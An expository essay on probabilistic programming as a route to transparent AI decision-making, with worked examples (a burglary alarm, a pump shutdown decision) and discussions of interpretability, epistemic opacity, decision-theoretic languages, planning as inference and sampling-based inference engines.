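# Probabilistic programming as a route to transparent AI decision-making

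## What a probabilistic program is, and what transparency can mean

Probabilistic programming means writing statistical models as computer programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, and its author ties part of it to observed data. Together, the choices and the data define a probability model. A probabilistic programming language (PPL) is a language for writing such programs that comes with general-purpose software for inferring the probable causes of the data. Statisticians use PPLs to analyse data, cognitive scientists use them to model human thinking, and engineers have applied them to computer vision and robotics.

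Probabilistic programming is relevant to AI decision-making because it puts a system's assumptions into code that a person can read. Much of current AI offers nothing comparable, and Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to say why an AI application produces a certain output for a given input. Readable code alone does not make a decision transparent, because transparency also depends on what happens between the code and the decision, and on what one means by "transparent".

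### From random choices to a posterior

De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, use a small example to illustrate all the basic terms. A house has an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake will set off. A burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake, independently, with probability 0.2. A neighbour, Mary, hears the alarm with probability 0.7 and calls if she hears it. The problem is to find the probability of a burglary, given that Mary has called.

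De Raedt and Kimmig write this in a language that extends logic programming. In the style of most other PPLs it would look roughly like this, where `flip(p)` stands for a coin that lands on "true" with probability p:

```
burglary   = sample(flip(0.1))
earthquake = sample(flip(0.2))
alarm      = burglary or earthquake
observe(flip(0.7 if alarm else 0.0), true)   # Mary calls
return burglary
```

Each `sample` is a random choice. Burglary and earthquake are latent variables, meaning quantities in the model that nobody observes and that the system has to infer. Their probabilities before anyone takes the phone call into account are the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data for given values of the latent variables: here 0.7 if the alarm rang and zero if it did not. The `observe` line conditions the program on the call, which means that each possible history now counts in proportion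 to how probable it makes the call. The probabilities that result are the posterior. Bayes' rule ties the terms together, with X for the latent variables and Y for the data:

p(X | Y) = p(Y | X) × p(X) / p(Y)

The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the data. For the alarm, one can do the whole calculation by hand.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Prior | Likelihood of the call | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
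|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| yes | no | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.286 |
| no | yes | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.643 |
| no | no | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column adds up to 0.196, which is p(Y). Adding the posteriors of the two rows with a burglary gives 0.357, the figure De Raedt and Kimmig reach. The call raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to about 0.36, but an earthquake is still the more likely cause.

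Their full example has another neighbour, John, who hears the alarm with probability 0.4. If he calls too, the probability of a burglary stays at exactly 0.357. A reader who suspects a mistake can find the explanation in the code, where the `0.0` in the `observe` line rules out a call without an alarm. Mary's call therefore already makes the alarm certain, and John's adds no information. Anyone who thinks that neighbours sometimes call for no reason can point to the `0.0` and change it.

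The hard part is computing p(Y), the divisor. Four combinations are easy to add up, but when a latent variable can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018), a graduate textbook, works through a case where the integral has an exact solution, in which a coin of unknown bias (its chance of heads) has landed heads once. If every bias from 0 to 1 was equally probable beforehand, seeing heads raises the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 from 0.3 to 0.51.

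Most models don't allow this shortcut. The textbook's other running example is a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on a given image yields a posterior over the strings that could have produced it. For one noisy image, the probability is split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY" because the noise makes the fourth character nearly impossible to read. This is more useful than a single confident guess. But an exact calculation would have to sum over every possible string, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so software has to approximate the posterior.

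### The model and the inference engine

With a PPL, a person writes the model and the language supplies the inference engine, the algorithm that computes or approximates the posterior. Almost all programming languages can generate random numbers, but ordinary languages lack a construct for conditioning and an evaluator that carries it out, as van de Meent and colleagues explain. Before PPLs, a statistician who changed a model often had to write a new inference algorithm to match, which made revision slow and painful.

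The textbook describes one way to keep the model separate from the inference algorithm. The program runs as ordinary code until it reaches a `sample` or an `observe`, then pauses and sends a message to a controller. The message contains the place in the program, the probability distribution that applies there and, at an `observe`, the observed value. The controller returns a value for the random choice at a `sample`, or records how probable the observed value was at an `observe`, and the program continues. Inference algorithms differ in how the controller handles these messages, so a user can replace the algorithm without changing the model. The record of all the random choices in one run is called a trace, and many engines approximate the posterior with a large collection of traces.

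This arrangement lets people check the model and the engine separately. An inspector can dispute whether 0.1 is the right rate of burglary without considering the engine, and an engineer can test the engine on models that have exact solutions. But the inspector has to examine the engine as well as the model, since a correct program with a faulty engine still gives wrong probabilities.

The interface also does not require the model to be readable. The engine needs access to the random choices but not to the code between them. Inference in the Captcha program would work just the same if the function that draws the image were a precompiled binary in another language, provided the function always returned the same output for the same input. Van de Meent and colleagues count "non-interpretable and entirely abstract" models among the useful ones that a PPL can express. The language therefore permits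 readable models but does not guarantee them, because readability depends on how the author writes the program.

### Programs compared with fixed networks

Researchers drew probability models as diagrams before they wrote them as programs. A Bayesian network has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends directly on another. The alarm example fits such a diagram easily. Van de Meent and colleagues show that if a language is restricted so that functions cannot call themselves (no recursion), software can convert any program in it into a finite diagram of all the possible branches before running it.

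Some recursive programs cannot be drawn as a finite diagram with a node for each possible random choice. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) gives a short program that counts how many tails a fair coin shows before its first heads, given that the count exceeds one. Its recursive function flips the coin and returns zero on heads; on tails it calls itself and adds one to the result. The number of tails has no limit, so the diagram would need infinitely many nodes, even though the program is only a few lines long and any run that ends uses finitely many flips. Loops have the same effect when their length is random.

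The programmer also does not need to know how many objects the model describes. Milch and Russell, in a survey of probabilistic languages, stress uncertainty about which objects exist, as well as about the properties of a fixed set. Ferris, in a presentation titled *BLOG*, gives the simple example of an urn holding an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. The task is to infer how many balls the urn holds and whether the same ball was drawn twice. Tracking an unknown number of aircraft is a practical version of this. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, designed the BLOG language for such problems. Its models can cover worlds with varying and unbounded numbers of objects.

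This freedom lets a few lines of code describe a model that nobody could draw as a diagram, but a reader can no longer tell from those lines which variables will exist in a particular run, or even whether the run will end. Van de Meent and colleagues give the example of a program that writes random arithmetic expressions. At each step it nests a further operation with probability 0.3, and most of its expressions are short. If that probability is raised above one half, the program has a nonzero chance of never stopping, even though its code is almost identical.

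Probabilistic programming languages came out of statistics, AI and programming-language research. BUGS, from the mid-1990s, gave statisticians an intentionally restrictive language for models with finitely many variables. In the same decade, David Poole and Taisuke Sato added probabilities to logic programming, a branch that De Raedt and Kimmig survey. Church appeared in 2008, after BLOG. It is based on the programming language Lisp, and *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) describes it as universal because its models can be arbitrary programs. The paper also shows how to run inference on any of them. Stan continued the statistical approach of BUGS and is now among the most popular tools. *Venture* (2014) presents a descendant of Church with an additional language in which users specify their own inference strategies. Pyro builds on PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Gen,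 an extension of the language Julia, also lets users program the inference. In Venture and Gen, a person may have written some of the inference code as well as the model, so a reviewer has to read both.

### Three meanings of transparency

Researchers often mean different things when they call a model "interpretable". Lipton (2016) set out to separate these meanings in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. His distinctions fit probabilistic programs well, although he wrote about systems that learn from labelled examples and only touched on Bayesian methods.

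The strictest sense is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The table above shows those calculations for the alarm. Lipton notes that a large model may take little work to use, as when each prediction from an enormous decision tree follows a single short path. Probabilistic programs tend to be the opposite, with code that fits on a page but a computation that no one could work through by hand.

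Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation. Probabilistic programs have their best claim to transparency here, because the author can name each latent variable after something in the world and write each assumption on its own line. Lipton also argues that a legal right to an explanation would, in practice, require explanations to rest on falsifiable claims and give the person affected a way to contest them and have the decision changed. "Burglaries happen with probability 0.1" is a falsifiable claim, while a weight in a large neural network usually is not.

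A variable's name can still mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, which is a weighted sum of factors. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so the meaning of "vaccination" in the model depends on the other factors included. Latent variables in a program have the same problem. The 0.357 for a burglary holds only if nothing besides burglaries and earthquakes can trigger the alarm.

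Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem. In a PPL, the counterpart of the learning procedure is the inference engine, and its theory is fairly good. Under mild conditions, averages over posterior samples approach the true posterior averages as the number of samples grows. However, this result does not bound the error in a user's single, finite run.

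Lipton does not consider any family of models inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough variables, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same standard should apply to probabilistic programs, since most readers surely could not follow five thousand lines of recursive code.

### Readable models and added explanations

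Lipton distinguishes all this from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the distinction to decide which systems people should use when the stakes are high. She criticizes the common practice of building a simpler model to imitate a black box and presenting the imitation as an explanation. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, she argues, the original would be unnecessary. The imitation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, with no sign of which one.

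An explanation can also match a system's outputs without correctly describing how the system computes them. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, so the fitted model may not use the same information as COMPAS.

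Her alternative is to use a model that people can read from the start. She offers no single definition of one, because what counts as readable varies by field. Such a model usually has a form constrained to be useful to people or to respect what experts know about the domain, and she lists causality and "structural (generative) constraints" among the possibilities. A probabilistic program that follows the known workings of a process fits that description. Its code is the model, so readers can examine the assumptions directly rather than through a second model that imitates it.

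Rudin argues that the common belief that readable models predict less well is a myth. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then repairing the data improved it considerably. This is good evidence for structured data with meaningful features, and she limits her claim to such data, conceding that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. None of her cases is a probabilistic program, and most of her examples are sparse models that a person can evaluate in seconds. A probabilistic program that requires a long inference run has text similar to these models, but its computation is very different.

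### Opacity in the computation

Philosophers discussed that gap in computer simulation before the present debate about AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps, too quickly, for any individual or group to check. Even a scientist who wrote every equation in a model may be unable to follow how it produced its output.

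The argument applies to probabilistic programs with little adjustment. Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, and one of his two turning points is the first use on electronic computers of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities from large numbers of random draws. Many inference engines use these methods. He adds that finding an exact formula would remove the opacity between a model and its application. So the opacity comes from how one solves a model, and the same model can be open or opaque depending on the method. For example, anyone can check the formula for the coin of unknown bias, but no one will check the million draws an engine might use to estimate the same answer.

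Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think Humphreys defines opacity too narrowly, since a method can be hard to understand for reasons other than the number of its steps. Others doubt that opacity is much of an objection. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations that were inscrutable in practice. He treats opacity as a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of surveying the steps behind it. That seems right for physics, where a later experiment may catch an error, but a person whom a court detains or a bank refuses has less recourse.

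A probabilistic program's code can be decomposable, and it can be a readable model in Rudin's sense, if the programmer wrote it with that aim and kept unreadable components out. It is simulatable only when it is very small. Its inference is opaque in Humphreys' strong sense whenever the engine needs long sampling runs, which is common for realistic models. The case for probabilistic programming as a route to transparent decisions therefore depends on whether people can check a computation they cannot follow, and on whether the code's plain names make them overestimate how well they understand it.

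## From program to decision: a worked example

The program in this example decides whether to shut down a pump, and it is small enough for a reader to check every step by hand, including those an inference engine normally performs. The pump has a vibration alarm, a thermometer, and a bearing that may be faulty. The alarm has sounded, the temperature is high, and an operator has to choose between stopping the pump and letting it run. All the numbers are illustrative.

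```
fault     = sample(flip(0.02))
broken    = sample(flip(0.05))       # the vibration sensor
p_alarm   = 0.5 if broken else (0.95 if fault else 0.03)
p_hot     = 0.7 if fault else 0.1
observe(flip(p_alarm), true)         # the alarm has sounded
observe(flip(p_hot), true)           # the temperature is high
p_fault   = posterior(fault)
cost_run  = 50 * p_fault
cost_stop = 20
return "shut down" if cost_run > cost_stop else "keep running"
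```

The first six lines define the model. The bearing is faulty with probability 0.02, and the sensor is broken with probability 0.05, independently of the bearing. A broken sensor sounds the alarm half the time, whatever the state of the bearing. A working sensor sounds it with probability 0.95 if the bearing is faulty and 0.03 if it is not. The temperature is high with probability 0.7 if the bearing is faulty and 0.1 otherwise.

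Line seven calls the inference engine, and the last three lines use its result to choose an action. Shutting down costs 20, whether the pump is faulty or sound. Running a faulty pump costs 50, and running a sound one costs nothing.

### The probabilities by hand

The program has two latent variables with two values each, so it has only four possible histories. The calculation is the same as for the burglary, except that we also multiply by a second likelihood, for the temperature.

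| Fault | Sensor broken | Prior | × alarm | × high temperature | Posterior, alarm only | Posterior, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.00035 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| yes | no | 0.019 | 0.01805 | 0.01264 | 0.254 | 0.693 |
| no | yes | 0.049 | 0.02450 | 0.00245 | 0.345 | 0.134 |
| no | no | 0.931 | 0.02793 | 0.00279 | 0.393 | 0.153 |

The alarm alone raises the probability of a fault from 0.02 to 0.26, and the high temperature raises it further to 0.71. The probability that the sensor is broken rises from 0.05 to 0.35 after the alarm, then falls to 0.15 once the high temperature is included. The thermometer has no connection to the vibration sensor, but a hot pump makes a real fault more likely, and a real fault would explain the alarm without a broken sensor.

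A likelihood ratio shows how much each reading contributes. It is the probability of the reading if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there is none. For the alarm, one has to average over working and broken sensors:

with a fault: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9275

without a fault: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0535

The ratio is about 17.3. For the temperature it is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. The prior odds of a fault are 0.02 to 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 17.3 gives odds of 0.354, which is a probability of 0.26. Multiplying again by 7 gives odds of 2.48, which is a probability of 0.71. The two ratios can be multiplied because the readings are independent in the model once the state of the bearing is fixed.

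The operator can also see from the same arithmetic that broken sensors cause nearly half of the false alarms (0.025 out of 0.0535), though they are only 5% of all sensors. If no sensor were broken, the alarm's ratio would be almost 32.

An engine that can't list every history can estimate these answers by repeated simulation. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, illustrates the method with an election poll of 100 voters that splits 51 to 49. The engine runs the program millions of times, discards every run that doesn't reproduce the poll, and counts how often each candidate wins in the rest. The leader's chance of winning is 0.58, higher than their 0.51 share of the poll. For the pump, about 18,200 runs in a million would reproduce both readings, and about 13,000 of those would have a faulty bearing.

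### From a probability to an action

The expected cost of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's cost times its probability. Keeping the pump running has an expected cost of 50 times the probability of a fault. After the alarm alone, that is 13.1, which is less than the 20 for shutting it down, so the operator should keep it running. After both readings it is 35.6, so the operator should shut it down. The decision threshold is a fault probability of 20 / 50 = 0.4, where the two options have the same expected cost.

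Anyone who doubts a number can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. The two readings together multiply the prior odds of a fault by about 121, and shutting down is the better choice only if the resulting odds are above 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.667. The decision to shut down would therefore change if the fault rate were below about 0.55%, instead of the assumed 2%. It would also change if running a faulty pump cost less than 28, or if shutting down cost more than 35.6.

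The decision is thus more sensitive to the costs than to the probabilities. An error by a factor of 1.8 in either cost is enough to reverse it, whereas any one of the seven probabilities would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 3.5. An engineer with limited time to improve this program should probably work on the costs, although the layout of the code doesn't show that they matter more.

### What an inspector can read

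| Stage | What the inspector finds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Seven probabilities, and which events depend on which | Compare them with maintenance records and sensor tests |
| Trace | The random choices in one run, such as "fault, sensor working", which has the weight 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 | Ask whether such a case can occur, and whether the weight follows from the code |
| Posterior | 0.71 for a fault, 0.15 for a broken sensor | Recompute it by hand or with a different engine |
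| Costs | 20 for stopping, 50 for running a faulty pump | Consult the accounts, and the people who would bear the loss |
| Threshold | 0.4 | Divide 20 by 50 |

Four of these five items are in the code or follow from it in one step. The fifth, the posterior, exists only after inference. An inspector can also use the finished program to ask what would have happened to this pump had the operator let it run. But reading the code does not reveal what its author left out. This program, for example, omits the weather, although a hot day also raises the temperature.

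### Keeping beliefs apart from costs

The program's probabilities describe the pump, and the costs describe what the owner could lose. *Basic decision problems*, a course text, lists the two as separate ingredients of any decision problem. It calls gains and losses of every kind "utility", because people may lose time, energy or health as well as money.

The separation helps people find out what they disagree about. Suppose that only the alarm has sounded, and the program returns "keep running". A technician objects because pumps of this age fail more often, and puts the fault rate at 5%. With that prior, the probability of a fault is 0.48, and shutting down is right. A manager accepts the 0.26 but objects because the replacement bearing is out of stock, so a breakdown would cost 80. Her threshold is 20 / 80 = 0.25, and shutting down is right again. Both want the same action, so discussing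 only the action would not show that their reasons differ. Each objection requires changing only one number. They can settle the technician's claim by checking maintenance records and the manager's by calling the supplier.

People can still dispute the costs when the program states them on a separate line. The figure of 50 may combine a repair bill, lost production and some risk of injury to workers, and readers can argue about the weight given to injury only if the author lists each part. Two people who agree on every fact about the pump may still disagree about that weight, and more data will not resolve the disagreement.

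A firm could instead train a classifier to map readings directly to an action, using past readings that experts have labeled "shut down" or "keep running". If the experts reasoned as above, the classifier would learn to stop the pump only when the alarm sounds and the temperature is high. A person can follow that rule more easily than the program, and it would pass Lipton's strictest test, simulatability. But nobody can recover the fault rate or the costs from it. If the cost of a breakdown rises to 80, the alarm alone is enough reason to stop the pump. The program's owner changes one number, while the classifier's owner has to notice that the labels are out of date, get new ones and retrain.

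The contrast is weaker with a classifier that outputs the probability of a fault instead of an action. The operator can then apply the threshold separately, and the costs stay visible. But the output still doesn't show how much of the probability comes from the fault rate and how much from the sensor's reliability, so the technician's objection is harder to trace to a specific assumption than the manager's.

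The classifier has one clear advantage in that it can be built without knowing that a working sensor detects 95% of faults. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for Captchas, where training a neural network requires a very large number of hand-labelled images, while the probabilistic approach requires someone who can write a program that generates similar images. A readable program may not be possible when nobody understands the process well enough to write it down.

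### Languages with decisions built in

In the pump program, the decision rule is ordinary code that follows the inference. Some languages make the decision part of the model. *DTProbLog* (Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues, 2010) adds decisions and rewards to ProbLog, a language that extends logic programming with probabilities. A programmer marks a decision with a question mark where a random fact would have a probability, and lists rewards on separate lines. The software then looks for the set of decisions, called a strategy, with the highest expected reward.

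*Umbrella*, a KU Leuven tutorial for the language, sets the probability of rain at 0.3 and of wind at 0.5. The decisions are whether to take an umbrella and whether to take a raincoat. Staying dry has a reward of 60, carrying the umbrella −2, wearing the raincoat −20, and having the umbrella break in wind and rain −40. The best strategy is to take the umbrella but not the raincoat, which gives an expected reward of 43.

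That answer is easy to check. With the umbrella alone, a person stays dry with probability 0.85, which is worth 51. Subtracting 2 for carrying it and 6 for the 0.15 chance of breaking it leaves 43. Going out with nothing scores 42, the raincoat alone 40, and both together 32. The umbrella is best by only one point, and raising the chance of wind from 0.5 to 0.54 would make it better to leave it at home. A user who sees only the best strategy and its score can't tell that the choice was so close or so sensitive to wind, so the second-best score may be as useful to an inspector as the best one.

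Checking every strategy soon becomes impractical, since n yes-or-no decisions allow 2ⁿ strategies. Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen (2025), in *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation*, present a language called dappl in which the pump's decision would look like this:

```
choose [Stop, Run]
| Stop -> reward -20
| Run  -> if fault then reward -50 else ()
```

The software prunes the search with an optimistic bound. Someone who could see the bearing would stop the pump only when it was faulty, at an expected cost of 0.71 × 20 = 14.2. No operator who has to act on the readings can do better. When there are many decisions, the software computes such a bound for a partly specified strategy and discards all its completions if the bound is worse than the expected cost of a complete strategy it has already found. The pruning never discards the best strategy, so the result is exact. To make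 this possible, the language allows only discrete variables and bounded loops.

All these languages need a definite probability for every random event. Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, relax this requirement. Their programs may contain a rule that an event leads to one of two results, without a probability for either. In one of their small examples, the probability of a result lies between 0.30 and 0.58, depending on how the open cases turn out. A decision problem then has two answers, the strategy with the best guaranteed expected reward and the strategy with the best possible expected reward. If the two strategies differ, an inspector can see that the programmer's ignorance affects the decision, which would be hidden if the program used an arbitrary 0.5 instead.

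Researchers who prove properties of programs have also adopted the separation. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses a language with different statements for random events, open choices, costs and observations, so a reader can tell from the syntax which of these a line contains.

### Several decisions in a row

Now suppose the alarm has sounded, the thermometer reading will arrive in an hour, and waiting is free. The operator can commit to an action at once. Keeping the pump running whatever the reading has an expected cost of 13.1, and stopping it costs 20. Or the operator can adopt a policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible situation. Here the policy is to stop the pump if the temperature turns out to be high and otherwise keep it running.

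Evaluating the policy means working backwards from the last decision. The temperature will be high with probability 0.26, and stopping then costs 20. If it is normal, the probability of a fault falls to 0.11 and running has an expected cost of 5.3. The expected cost over both cases is 9.1, compared with 13.1 without the reading, so the thermometer reading is worth at most 4.

The threshold of 0.4 no longer applies after this change. As long as waiting costs nothing, stopping at once is never better than waiting, however probable the fault, because the operator can still stop later. If an hour of running a damaged pump has its own cost, there is a threshold again, but its value is different and depends on everything the operator might learn and do afterwards. The threshold is the easiest item to inspect in a single decision, but in a sequence of decisions it is the output of another long computation.

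Planning researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) writes these processes as logic programs with decisions and utilities, much like DTProbLog. It distinguishes finding the best decision from evaluating a particular decision given some evidence. An auditor who wants to know whether an operator acted reasonably needs only the evaluation, which requires no search over alternatives.

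### Planning as inference

Another approach also uses the inference engine to choose actions. The program treats the policy as another latent variable, with a prior, and treats reward as if it were data. Van de Meent and colleagues list a policy prior and a simulated world, conditioned on rewards, among the problems that suit a PPL. This approach is appealing because someone who has a model and an engine needs no separate planning software.

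The usual way to turn a reward into something like a likelihood is to take its exponential. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes the common scheme, in which a policy's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward. For the pump after both readings, stopping has weight e⁻²⁰ and running has weight e⁻³⁵·⁶. With equal priors, the most probable policy is the one with the lowest expected cost, and here the posterior probability of stopping is about six million times that of running.

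The result changes if the exponential comes before the average. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, analyse a family of objectives of this form, where R is the total reward and λ is a positive number that sets the attitude to risk:

(1/λ) × log( average of exp(λR) )

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary expected reward. Larger values favour gambles. With λ = 1, stopping the pump scores −20. Running it scores about −1.2, because the 29% chance that nothing is wrong dominates the average and the 71% chance of losing 50 contributes almost nothing. The planner would therefore keep running a pump that is probably faulty. With costs in these units, it chooses the correct action only if λ is below about 0.055. An inspector could approve every probability and both costs and still miss the cause of the bad decision, which is the value of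 λ, a setting of the planning method.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different computations. Some look for the single most probable combination of actions and events. Others look for the best fixed list of actions, averaged over events. Both give the right plan when the outcome of every action is certain, but either can fail when chance plays a part. A fixed list of actions cannot respond to what happens along the way. In the pump example, using one means choosing "keep running" before the thermometer reading arrives, at a cost of 13.1 instead of 9.1.

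They propose a version of inference that does match planning and an approximate algorithm for problems with too many states to list. On 5,000 small random problems, the algorithm beat the other kinds of inference when outcomes were highly uncertain. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact versions of the older methods did better. They also built a problem in which an agent can give up some reward to make its surroundings require fewer reactions. Their algorithm left the surroundings alone and earned a reward of 1. A strong older planner based on fixed lists of actions chose the simpler surroundings and earned 0.33, even though it made a new plan at every step. Someone watching that planner could easily have mistaken a limitation of its inference for a preference written into its rewards.

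Planning also makes inference harder. *Probabilistic Planning by Probabilistic Programming* (2018), which reports on two such systems, cautions that most rely on random sampling and can perform poorly when observations are improbable. About 2% of the pump program's runs reproduce both the alarm and the high temperature. For three independent pumps that all show both readings, the share is about six in a million.

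## How inference is computed, and how its errors are found

A person can check the pump's posterior line by line because the table has only four rows. Engines for larger models replace the table with random runs, long chains or simplified distributions, and an inspector examines something different in each case. An error in the engine can change the decision even when every line of the model is correct.

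### Exact answers

An exact enumeration engine builds a table with a row for every combination of the latent variables. Symbolic engines work with formulas instead. For a coin with unknown bias x that has landed heads once, multiplying a flat prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives a posterior density of 2x, so the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Both methods produce a derivation that anyone can repeat, with no random error.

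Most realistic models are too large or too complicated for either method, but exact engines are still useful as a reference for testing the approximate ones.

### Counting and weighting runs

The election poll example used rejection sampling, in which the engine discards every run that doesn't reproduce the evidence. Of 1,000 runs of the pump program, about 18 survive, and on average 71% of these have a faulty bearing. The standard error measures how far that share typically is from the true posterior. With 18 runs, it is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 18), or about 0.11. The decision threshold of 0.4 is nearly three standard errors below 0.71, and an estimate from 18 runs would fall below it about four times in a thousand.

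The same engine can be much less reliable when the decision is closer. After the alarm alone, 1,000 runs leave 71 and the standard error falls to 0.05. But the posterior is 0.261, close to the threshold of 0.25 for the manager who expected a breakdown to cost 80. The engine would recommend the wrong action to her about four times in ten. She would need about 85,000 runs to put two standard errors between the posterior and her threshold. An inspector therefore needs to know both the standard error and the threshold to judge how reliable a recommendation is.

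Rejection sampling is the easiest sampling method to explain, because every surviving run is a complete history that a person can read and the posterior is a simple count, but it discards 98% of the runs. Likelihood weighting keeps all the runs and weights each by the probability it gives to the evidence. A run with a fault and a working sensor has a weight of 0.665, and a run with neither a fault nor a broken sensor has a weight of 0.003. The posterior probability of a fault is the faulty runs' share of the total weight. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.05, half that of rejection sampling.

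Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights in stages. *A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) describes a version in which the engine launches many copies of the program and pauses each at the next `observe`. Once all the copies have paused, the engine weights them, kills some low-weight copies, and forks high-weight ones into several copies. The resulting copies then continue.

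Of 1,000 copies of the pump program, about 20 start with a faulty bearing. After the alarm, forking turns these into about 261 copies, and weighting by the temperature raises their share of the total weight to 0.71. The average weights at the two stages are 0.071 and 0.257. Their product, 0.018, is the overall probability of the data, which statisticians use to compare models. The 261 copies descend from only about 20 original runs, though, so they contain less information than 261 independent runs would. An inspector can detect this if the engine records which run each copy came from.

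### Inference strategies written by the user

In the pump program, the engine wastes most of its runs on sound bearings. Programmable inference lets a user write a different way of drawing the runs, called a proposal. If the owner draws a fault with probability 0.5 instead of 0.02, the engine multiplies the weight of each faulty run by 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and the weight of each sound run by 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. These factors correct for the changed probabilities, so the estimate still tends to 0.71 as the number of runs grows.

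| How the engine draws 1,000 runs of the pump program | Estimate tends to | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From the program, discarding mismatches | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| From the program, with weights | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Fault with probability 0.5, with weights | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| The same, but never a broken sensor | 0.82 | 0.01 |

All four rows use the same model code, but the strategy in the last row gives a wrong answer because it never draws a broken sensor. Weights correct a proposal only if the proposal can produce every history that the posterior allows, a condition that *Correctness of Sequential Monte Carlo Inference for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2020) states formally. The strategy still has the smallest standard error in the table, because a standard error measures only how much the runs vary.

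Gen, a language built on Julia, lets users write such strategies as code and handles the weights for them. In *SMCP3*, Lew, Matheos and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to SMC proposals that are themselves probabilistic programs. When new data arrive, such a proposal might revise earlier choices through a long random computation. Its weight is hard to work out by hand because the computation could have reached the same result by many routes. In SMCP3, the user pairs the proposal with a second program that proposes a way back from the result, and the system calculates the weights from the two. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) links the method to safety in its summary of the paper, arguing that an AI system should act cautiously and ask questions when unsure what people want, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty (CHAI, *SMCP3*, 2023).

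Computing the weights automatically also makes inference code easier to review. A poorly chosen proposal makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change its long-run value, so the reviewer can focus on whether the proposal covers every possibility.

### Chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one complete history and repeatedly changes it. In the simplest version for the pump, the engine picks one of the two latent variables at random and proposes to flip it. If the new history has a higher product of prior and likelihood than the old one, the engine accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. Going from a sound bearing to a faulty one, with a working sensor, raises the product from 0.0028 to 0.0126, so the engine always accepts that change. It accepts the reverse change 22% of the time. In the long run, the chain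 spends 71% of its steps in histories with a fault. The engine never has to compute p(Y), because it cancels out of every ratio.

An inspector can read any single state of the chain, such as "fault, sensor working", but can learn nothing about the pump from the order of the states. The chain may switch from a sound bearing to a faulty one at step 4,012 only because the engine happened to pick that variable. So even when the model is readable, the sampler's path is not, and a printout of it would not help someone contest the decision. However, the draws together should have certain mathematical properties, which people can test without following the path.

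Changing one variable at a time is slow in models with hundreds of continuous latent variables. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), Stan's default method, treats the posterior as a landscape in which probable values lie low. It gives an imaginary ball a random push, calculates the ball's path in small steps from the slope of the landscape, and proposes the point where the ball stops. The ball can travel a long way without leaving the probable region, so successive draws differ more. Because HMC needs slopes and yes-or-no variables like the pump's have none, a programmer usually has to sum over such variables first.

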